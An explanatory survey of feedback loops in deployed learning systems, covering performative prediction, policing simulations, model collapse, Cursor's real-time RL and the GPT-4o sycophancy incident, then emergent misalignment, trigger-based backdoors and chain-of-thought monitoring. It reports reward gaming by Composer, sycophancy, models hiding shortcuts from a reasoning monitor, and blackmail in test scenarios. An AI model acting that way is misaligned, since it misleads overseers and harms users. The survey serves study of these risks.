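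The proof is short because regret bounds already allow each observation to depend on the current model. These bounds apply to the observed data points, whereas stability concerns averages over all the data that could have been observed. The difference between the two has an expected value of zero in each round, whatever happened before, so the differences sum to zero in expectation.

The navigation service can achieve this by retraining on all past days instead of only the latest one. If its first prediction is 0, the next ones are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and they approach 1/2. The road is jammed on about half the days, and no constant prediction would have done much better on that record. But the road still alternates between jammed and clear.

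The training methods that Farina and Perdomo analyse keep the parameters within fixed limits, and those limits may themselves prevent runaway feedback. Their suggestion that their theorem explains why common training methods prevent it therefore goes too far. For example, if the platform with b = 1.5 and no penalty caps its predictions at 60 minutes, retraining drives the prediction up to 60, and people watch for 100 minutes. The model is then stable, because 60 is the permitted value closest to 100.

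Reaching a stable mixture can also take many releases. For convex losses, Farina and Perdomo's bound for gradient descent is 1.5GW/√T, where G is the largest gradient and W the width of the parameter range. If both equal 1, the bound reaches 0.01 after 22,500 releases. In a second paper, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly

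n log(1/τ)

for a model with n parameters and a tolerance τ. After each release, the algorithm estimates the slope of the loss from the resulting data and discards the part of the parameter range on the uphill side. Once the remaining region is small enough, it calculates how often to use each released model. For small tolerances, Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

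Farina and Perdomo have in mind a platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but releases only a few dozen models a year. Such a platform could use the method for a scoring formula with ten parameters, but a network with a billion parameters would need billions of releases. The theorem also requires a convex loss, and they construct a case with a nonconvex loss in which every mixture misses stability by at least 1/4. When εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer doesn't need to randomise, because a single model with the average parameters of the algorithm's mixture is stable.

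### Slow responses and several models

People rarely adjust to a new model immediately. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier setup by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj in which a fraction α of the data shifts to match the current model in each round and the rest carries over from the previous round. In the watch-time recursion with a = 1 and no penalty, the error is then multiplied by 1 − α(1 − b) each round.

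| Feedback b | Factor, immediate response | Factor, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | −− grows by 1.5 | grows by 1.05 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 (grows, alternating) | 0.75 |

With b = 0.5, the slow response means that convergence takes 90 rounds instead of seven. With b = 1.5, the loop diverges, but so slowly at first that a short trial could not distinguish it from the harmless loop with b = 0.5. Starting from zero, the prediction after five rounds is 5.5 minutes with b = 1.5 and 4.5 minutes with b = 0.5. After 100 rounds, the predictions are about 2,600 and 20 minutes.

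Feedback can also be negative, as when a road empties because an app predicts a jam. With b = −1.5, retraining diverges if people respond immediately but converges if they respond slowly. Waiting longer between updates helped in the switched systems with a dwell time, but here it can prevent convergence. The loop converges if the developer retrains on the newest data at least every 15 rounds, but diverges at intervals of 16 rounds or more, because by then people have responded almost fully to each version.

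The low-regret theorem also holds when the data depend on the whole history of models. It guarantees that no fixed model would have done much better on the data that occurred. However, a fixed model might have led people to produce quite different data, and the theorem does not cover how well it would have done on those data.

Several models can destabilise each other even if each would converge alone. Suppose two platforms share an audience, and each one's watch time follows

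10 + 0.5 × own prediction + 0.6 × the other's prediction.

Either platform's retraining would converge if the other platform's prediction stayed fixed. When both retrain, their predictions go from 0 to 10, 21, 33.1 and 46.4 minutes, and the error grows by 10% a round. A penalty of d = 0.2 on both platforms would stop the growth, but the same penalty on only one would not quite be enough.

Farina and Perdomo cite a general condition from Narang and colleagues, which requires the squares of all the models' ratios εβ/γ to add up to less than 1. If every ratio is 0.3, the condition holds for 11 models but not 12. Farina and Perdomo's own theorem has no such limit. If every developer uses a low-regret algorithm, the joint record of all their versions is a stable mixture, though again the individual models may keep changing.

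### How this compares with a stability proof in control

The contraction argument is a discrete-time Lyapunov argument. The Lyapunov function V is the distance from the current model to the stable one, and it shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each round of retraining. The loop gain is εβ/γ, the product of how strongly people respond to the model (ε) and how strongly training responds to the data (β/γ).

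Hardt's result for changing conditions resembles the use of a common Lyapunov function for switched systems. If |b|/(1 + d) stays below some fixed number less than 1, the effect of the starting model dies out even as the signal and feedback vary. If the signal and feedback also repeat with the seasons, the predictions settle into a repeating cycle.

An engineer chooses the speed at which cruise control should settle, whereas nobody chooses the stable point of retraining. But a contraction does limit how far away it can be. If an update moves the model by a distance s and the ratio is q, all later updates together can move it by at most

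s × q/(1 − q).

In the watch-time example with b = 0.5, the first update moves the prediction by 10 minutes, so later ones can add at most 10 more. A developer could check in advance whether that whole range is safe. With q = 0.9, the later updates could add 90 minutes.

This calculation needs a reliable value of q, and the theory has its own stationarity assumption. Perdomo and colleagues require the distribution map to stay fixed, so that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. The sensitivity ε must also hold for every pair of possible models, including unreleased ones, but past updates show only how people responded to past versions. If the platform later introduces automatic playback and b rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the earlier measurements still suggest that retraining will settle down, but the next retraining starts a runaway loop.

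## What feedback loops have deployed learning systems produced?

In a retraining loop, a model affects the data, and the data affects the next model. Outside researchers can seldom observe both effects in a live product. The best-known example, in predictive policing, therefore comes from a simulation, and a careful field experiment on search engines covers only the model's effect on the data. Two AI companies have described complete loops in their own products.

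### Predictive policing, in simulation

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where officers patrol, and what the officers find goes into the records for the next prediction. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with balls in an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every incident logged in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides where the officer goes, and the ball returns to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in, while the area the officer didn't visit adds none.

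If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The software never detects that the crime rates are equal, although an officer who chose which area to patrol by tossing a fair coin each morning would find out.

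If the crime rates differ, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, although patrols in proportion to crime would go to B on only 52% of days. This can take a very long time. If both areas start with the same large number of logged incidents, B's log must grow about 31 billion-fold before B gets 90% of the visits. When the rates are this close, early luck matters far more than the drift towards B. The drift is faster if the software discards old records, because each new incident then counts for more.

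The simulations used figures for Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The assumed crime rates were 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. In proportion to these rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100%.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where officers are patrolling. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, which is off by only three percentage points.

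Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that changes only the data going into the software. When an officer finds a crime, the police discard the record with a probability equal to that area's share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to A and the crime rates are equal, officers find nine times as many crimes in A as in B. The police then keep a tenth of A's records and nine tenths of B's, so the two areas count equally. This discards 82% of all records. Giving each record a weight that falls as patrols in its area increase would serve the same purpose without discarding any.

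They also tested the correction in 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles and other cities used. Without the correction, the predictions varied widely between runs and did not approach the right shares. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the right shares.

These results show that the feedback can run away, but none of them was observed in a police force. The crime rates came from a synthetic population that Lum and Isaac had built to study what would happen if Oakland used PredPol. The model assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting is skewed, and they warn that their correction might fail as a result.

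The policing loop distorts the records even if crime never changes, whereas the bank's risk estimates in the earlier loan example changed the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hypothetical hospital example of the opposite effect. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, follow-up care may prevent the return, making a useful warning look like an error.

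### How far search ranking moves clicks

Researchers can measure such an influence directly on search engines, because they can reorder the results without the company's help. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged results before they appeared on the screen. For each search, it randomly showed either the original page or one of several altered ones. The extension delayed the page by about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers removed unreliable data and each person's first four days.

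On Google, the first result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%, a relative drop of 44%. Swapping it with the third reduced its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, the combined effect of a lower position, advertisements and boxes reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

*Performative Power* calculates from another team's observational data that an advertisement in the top slot attracts about 21% more clicks than one in the second slot. The corresponding figure for Google's first result, estimated later, is 79%.

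Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore describe all the orders they tried as close to performatively stable. A search engine that ranked these results by raw clicks would tend to keep whatever order it started with. Relevance still had an effect, since Google's original first result got more clicks in first place than the original second or third result did when moved there. A company could separate the effects of relevance and position by shuffling the results on a small share of its own pages, as the extension did.

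This is real behaviour in ordinary use, so it is much better evidence than the urn. But the researchers recruited the participants personally, and almost 99% of the clicks were on Google. No search engine retrained on the altered clicks, so the experiment measures how strongly people respond to a ranking but not how much their response changes the next one.

### Models that train on model output

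Language models can influence their successors through the web, because people publish text that a model wrote and developers collect it to train later models. Researchers call the resulting decline in quality "model collapse."

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, attribute model collapse mainly to finite samples. If a rare word makes up one word in 1,000, and each model learns only from 1,000 words that the previous model wrote, the chance that the sample lacks the rare word is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. No later model can then recover it. Rare material disappears first, and after enough generations almost all variety is gone.

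In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. Each version of the model then generated a dataset of the same size to train the next. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each round's training data included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

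Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data with a model's output and adding the output to the existing data. They trained a series of small language models from scratch on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous dataset, the error on held-out stories rose with every generation. When the output was added to everything before it, the error stayed level or fell. Models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly, so dataset size alone does not explain the difference. In image models, the error rose slowly even with accumulation, and generated faces lost details such as glasses.

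Their analysis of linear models shows why accumulation helps. Let c be the average squared error that the noise in one dataset causes. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds another c. If the data accumulate, the nth dataset is only 1/n of the total, so its noise moves the model 1/n as far and adds only c/n². The sum of these terms never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. After 100 generations, the errors are roughly:

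| Data used to train the 100th model | Squared error |
|---|---|
| One synthetic dataset | 100c |
| Synthetic data only, but 100 times as much | 5.2c |
| One real dataset and 99 synthetic ones | 1.63c |
| 100 real datasets | 0.01c |

The last two rows explain much of the disagreement in this field. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a series as collapsed if its error grows without limit, so the third row does not count as collapsed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares the error with the error that the same amount of natural data would give. The third row's error is about 160 times larger, so it has collapsed by that standard.

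*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, though such a model has not necessarily become worse than its predecessor. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery from a collapse as nearly impossible.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. They consider full replacement unrealistic, because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They expect no catastrophic decline from accumulating data, but they do expect models to lose rare material, at a rate nobody knows. (Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the two papers are not independent.)

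Recent measurements of the web support accumulation as the more realistic case. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of them, and on more than a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT. The detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, so false alarms probably account for little of this. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a count by the company Graphite, in which AI-written articles have stayed at around half of new articles since early 2025.

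Old human writing thus remains available, and people keep adding to it. A developer who trained mainly on recent pages would still get a much larger synthetic share than one who used the whole archive. Accumulation also does not prevent a loss of variety. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. By its measure, these sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were. It found no significant evidence that factual accuracy had fallen. None of these surveys involved training a model on the pages, so they show that the material for a feedback loop exists but do not measure its effect on later models.

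### Cursor's five-hour loop

The makers of Cursor have deliberately created a feedback loop by training Composer, their coding model, on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. They collect billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current checkpoint and convert users' responses into rewards. They then adjust all the weights, test for regressions, and release the new checkpoint if it passes. They keep the full cycle to about five hours so that the data come from the model they are training, or a version close to it.

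In comparisons between groups of users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and the comparisons don't show whether users changed their habits in response.

The training also produced two faults. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. The developers at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. A real attempt then scores −0.6 points on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Training therefore increased invalid calls on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

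As in the policing loop, the system's action determined which outcomes entered the data. An officer in area A recorded nothing about area B, and a broken call removed a probable failure from the record. Jackson and colleagues do not report which signal revealed the broken calls, how long they continued, or how long the correction took.

The second fault was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often useful. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and code it didn't write could not lower its score, so Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the rate of edits fell steeply. This time the developers do say how they found the fault. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but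 they do not say how many checkpoints this took.

The edit rate was informative because it measured something the reward left out. A measure of quality per edit could have improved while the fault got worse. Suppose Composer makes 80 edits for 100 requests and users keep 60, or 75%. If it then skips the hard requests and makes only 50 edits, of which users keep 45, the share kept rises to 90%, but users get 15 fewer useful edits.

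Jackson and colleagues argue that such faults are harder to hide with real users than in simulated tasks, and that each attempt to exploit the reward amounts to a bug report. This is plausible when users' complaints reach the developers. The discarded tool calls are a counterexample, because the developers' rule kept the evidence out of the training data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company tested the update on users before releasing it, but the resulting model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

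OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change to GPT‑4o had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so how much that signal contributed is uncertain. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

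Before the release, the company had three relevant kinds of evidence:

- Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those that decided on releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease. But the trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the new reward used. If people approve of flattery in the short term, flattery raises both the reward and the trial score, so a good trial result is weak evidence that the training has worked. The testers' impressions were less precise but more independent of the reward.

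The correction went as follows:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the release |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Early usage, user feedback and internal signals make the problem clear; late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

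OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault, a few hours to reduce it and about another day to remove the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Restoring the old model did not undo what people had already done on the new one's advice.

OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. The first two measures address the missing test and the overruling of testers. Volunteers could still prefer a flattering model, so their ratings would need a check that does not depend on their approval.

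The GPT-4o case shows a single pass through the loop, from users' ratings to a changed model and back to users. It does not show the escalation over many rounds seen in the policing simulation. OpenAI interrupted the loop quickly and had an obvious earlier version to restore. A developer working at Cursor's fastest pace would release about 14 more checkpoints in the three days OpenAI took to recognise its mistake. If the fault had grown a little with each checkpoint, the developer would also have to work out which earlier one was still sound.

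## How far can a small training update change a model's behaviour?

Developers who release a checkpoint every few hours cannot repeat every test on each one. If a small change in the weights always caused only a small change in behaviour, they could test one version thoroughly and then measure only how far the weights had moved from it.

In a simple controller, the designer can calculate how changing a parameter will change behaviour. In dx/dt = (a − k)x, raising the gain k by 0.1 increases the deviation's decay rate by exactly 0.1, whatever the state. Adaptive control depends on such knowledge, which is available because the controller has few parameters and the designer's equations describe the effect of each. A language model has billions of weights, and no equation connects any of them to the advice it gives about medicines.

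### What fine-tuning does to the weights

During fine-tuning, the software calculates how each weight affects the error on the new examples and moves all the weights slightly to reduce it. Nothing in this procedure protects the model's behaviour on other inputs.

A model with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 1, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. A developer then fine-tunes the model on one new input, (1, 0), whose correct answer is 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but does not change w₂, because x₂ is zero. The model now answers the new input correctly, but it gives 4 for the old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task damages performance on an old one that uses the same weights.

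The weights (3, −1) would have given the correct output for both inputs, even though they are farther from the starting point (2.8 units) than the weights that made the old answer wrong (2 units).

In a large network, many tiny changes can also add up. Suppose one unit sums 10,000 inputs, each 1 or −1, and training changes every weight by 0.001. If the changes had random signs, the sum would typically shift by 0.1. If every change pushes the sum in the same direction, it shifts by 10. Training tends to produce coordinated changes because it moves all the weights to reduce the same error. If the sum is the log-odds of a harmful answer and starts at −6.9, a probability of 0.1%, then a shift of 0.1 barely alters that probability, but a shift of 10 raises it to 96%.

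Mathematicians can bound the change in a network's output by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer could amplify a difference. If each of 50 layers could double it, the product is 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Such a bound is correct but too loose to rule anything out.

Developers often train only a small addition to a model's weights, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, the smallest addition has 10,000 trained numbers, compared with 25 million in the full matrix. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found that a single addition of this smallest kind could make a model with 14 billion weights give harmful answers on subjects missing from its training data.

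### Insecure code and harmful advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered and named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they endorsed harm to people or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The fine-tuned model's rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, showed a weaker effect.

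Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. Fine-tuning on the same flawed code did not produce it to any notable degree when the user had asked for that code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The two flawed-code datasets contained the same replies and differed only in the requests, so an engineer who counted examples or compared only the replies could not have predicted which dataset would change the model's other answers.

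In another experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions with the trigger and to fewer than one in 1,000 without it. A tester who did not know the trigger would have approved the model.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to train a model on the narrow task without the wider damage. They varied the learning schedule, but found no strong case of a run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned. However, the model's internal activity while it read the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, helped to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The damage is uneven across questions, so developers could use such predictions to decide where to test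 first.

The effect of a training update also depends on the starting checkpoint. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended character before the usual alignment training. Models given identical alignment training afterwards could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. A fine-tuning dataset that was harmless for one base model therefore needs to be tested again when the base model changes.

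Researchers have found remedies for emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) traced much of it to a few internal features, including one associated with toxic characters in the original training text. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and then misbehaved elsewhere. Telling the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable largely stopped the spread, although the model still cheated on the tests. This is consistent with the computer security class result, where a legitimate request also kept the flawed code from affecting other behaviour. But a developer has to suspect a problem before applying either remedy.

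In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data could weaken a model's refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with roughly 30% of harmful test requests afterwards, up from about 5%. That model is now several generations old. Later alignment training has proved more durable in some tests, as Anthropic's experiments below show, but repeated fine-tuning can still degrade an aligned model's general abilities.

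### An update that damaged a sensor

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have a second model read this text for signs of misbehaviour. In control terms, the text is a sensor reading that a training update can alter.

Google reported such a case in October 2026. During a small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a solution that earns a good score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

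| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Shortcut-related terms in the written reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who watched only the written reasoning would have concluded that the training was working. The penalty could fall because the model took fewer shortcuts or because it wrote about them less, and training produced the second result. If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions give a fair count, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the written reasoning rose from 11 to 46.

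The effect on monitoring can be large. Suppose a monitor can detect only whether the reasoning mentions a shortcut, honest solutions never mention one, and the monitor may miss at most 10% of shortcuts. At the start, rejecting every solution with a mention would miss 11.2% of shortcuts, so the monitor would also have to reject about 11% of the remaining solutions at random. By the end, the same monitor would have to reject 73% of the remaining solutions, including 73% of the honest ones.

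This is a single case, and the run was not part of any production model. However, in a similar run after Google had made the reasoning no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which points to the penalty as the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI had already advised developers against strong training pressure on written reasoning, because such pressure can leave misbehaviour in place while removing the evidence.

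*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which training can make a model's reasoning misleading even when the penalty applies only to final answers. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because the answer depends on the text before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces that reasoning. The paper offers a remedy for each. Google's comparison run suggests that the effect is not always noticeable.

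Written reasoning is becoming a weaker sensor, even without accidents. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two imperfect indicators of how well reasoning can be monitored: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how far it can control what it writes in that reasoning. Better base models and some architecture changes increase the first ability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase the second. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

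A model can also acquire such an ability without anyone noticing. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but the benchmark that measures this did not exist when Google released the model.

### Alignment training that carries over

Emergent misalignment shows that a narrow training update can make a model behave harmfully in many other situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that good behaviour can also spread widely. They tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional scenarios where the model could serve its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

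Researchers first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training replies also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

A dataset of 3 million tokens did as well as the one with 85 million. In the smaller dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to act in a situation like the test. The quality of the data mattered more here than the quantity. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended character, the rate rose to 19%.

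Training on documents about that intended character and stories of AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that further training does not necessarily weaken alignment, but the later training itself targeted harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

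In the same research, training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The training had made the test less informative, much as Google's penalty had made the written reasoning less informative.

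Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gives a less favourable account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also saw signs of this. The models misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, and after training on the documents they still described Claude's beliefs differently from their own.

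The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues report methods that worked after others had failed. But the size of an update did not predict how widely it changed behaviour, which is a problem for a safety argument. Training on about 10,000 examples of resisting a temptation had only a minor effect on how a model responded to that same temptation, while training on 6,000 pieces of flawed code changed a model's answers about how to treat people.

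The stage of training may be a better guide. A team at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from the initial training combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, rather than from later reinforcement learning. If so, a change to those example replies deserves especially thorough testing. The team cautions that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

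### Limits on drift

Developers can penalise an update for moving too far from the tested model. In the two-weight example, a penalty on distance that counts as much as the error stops w₁ at 2, and the model then gives wrong answers to both the old and the new input. A penalty on changes in behaviour is usually more sensible than one on changes in weights. The standard measure is the KL divergence,

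KL = average of ln(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) over the new model's answers y.

Reinforcement learning then maximises the reward minus a multiple of this quantity.

Unlike a distance between weights, the KL divergence does limit behaviour. If the old model gives a harmful answer to some prompt with probability p and the new one with probability q, then

KL ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose p is 0.1% and the developer wants to guarantee that q stays below 1%. The formula then requires a KL divergence of at most 0.014 for that prompt. But raising the success rate on a task from 50% to 60% requires a divergence of at least 0.020, so this limit would prevent even a modest improvement. A limit of 0.1 would permit the improvement, but it would also let the rate of harmful answers reach 3.7%.

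In practice, developers average the divergence over many prompts, which weakens the guarantee further. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, and an update raises the probability of a harmful answer to such prompts from one in a million to certainty, the divergence on those prompts is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. If nothing else changes, the average over all prompts is below 0.014, so the update stays within even the strict limit.

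Limiting a model's average divergence from the original can still reduce forgetting. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues) divides learning between the weights, which change slowly, and the prompt, which an algorithm rewrites quickly to suit the task. Compared with reinforcement learning on the weights alone, this method kept KL divergence from the original model up to 70% lower, and the models forgot less. It also learned up to three times as efficiently and kept acquiring new tasks after weight-only training had stalled. But part of the adaptation is in the prompt, so comparing the weights would miss it.

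Another protection is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. In the two-weight example, training on both inputs leads to (3, −1) and preserves the old answer exactly. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) combined replay with a suitable learning-rate schedule. On prediction error and standard benchmarks, their updated models matched models retrained from scratch on all the data. These tests measured general ability, not rare harmful behaviour. Replay protects the behaviour that the old examples exercise, so a model can still lose a refusal that appears in none of them.

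Stability monitoring is meant to detect damage after it has occurred. Developers save a checkpoint after every round of fine-tuning and test it on the new task, on earlier tasks and on a fixed reference set of prompts. In trials with small models that learned a series of tasks, shifts in the answers to the reference set revealed harmful changes that did not show up in the task scores. This comparison takes little enough computation to run on every checkpoint, but the changes it can detect depend on the prompts. If 1,000 independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the true rate for prompts of that kind could still be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence). The result provides little evidence about other kinds of prompts, including ones with a trigger.

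Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to find the cause of a change as well as its size. It introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the pressure instead of training against the trait itself. That could help them avoid the mistake in Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt. Developers need to take the same care with a reference set, because once they train on prompts that resemble it, a good score no longer shows that the model behaves well elsewhere.

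## Is a model with frozen weights a fixed component?

Developers can avoid the side effects of training updates by freezing a model's weights. But many AI agents with frozen weights take notes, read documents and work for hours or days, and an agent may behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday.

On one view, a model with frozen weights is a fixed component because its context is only input, so testing the checkpoint is enough. The opposing view is that context accumulates while the system runs, so the system in use is no longer the one that testers approved.

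A pocket calculator with a memory key fits both views. Its circuits never change, but the number that the recall key displays depends on earlier keystrokes. The manufacturer can still test it thoroughly because the memory holds only one number. A language model's context can hold the text of several books, which makes thorough testing much harder.

### Learning from examples in the input

If a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, a language model will usually pair 3 with 6. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay the same.

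Gradient descent could learn the same task by adjusting w in y = wx. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.4, one step on half the mean squared error gives

w = 0.4 × (1×2 + 2×4)/2 = 2,

so the prediction for 3 is 6. An attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in the input, can get this answer without storing any w. It multiplies each example's answer by the match between that example's input and the new one:

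0.4 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3)/2 = 6.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that a simplified attention layer can always reproduce a step of gradient descent. They also trained small networks of these layers on random regression problems, and the trained networks either matched their construction or behaved very much like gradient descent. They expected this to explain only a limited part of what happens in full-size models.

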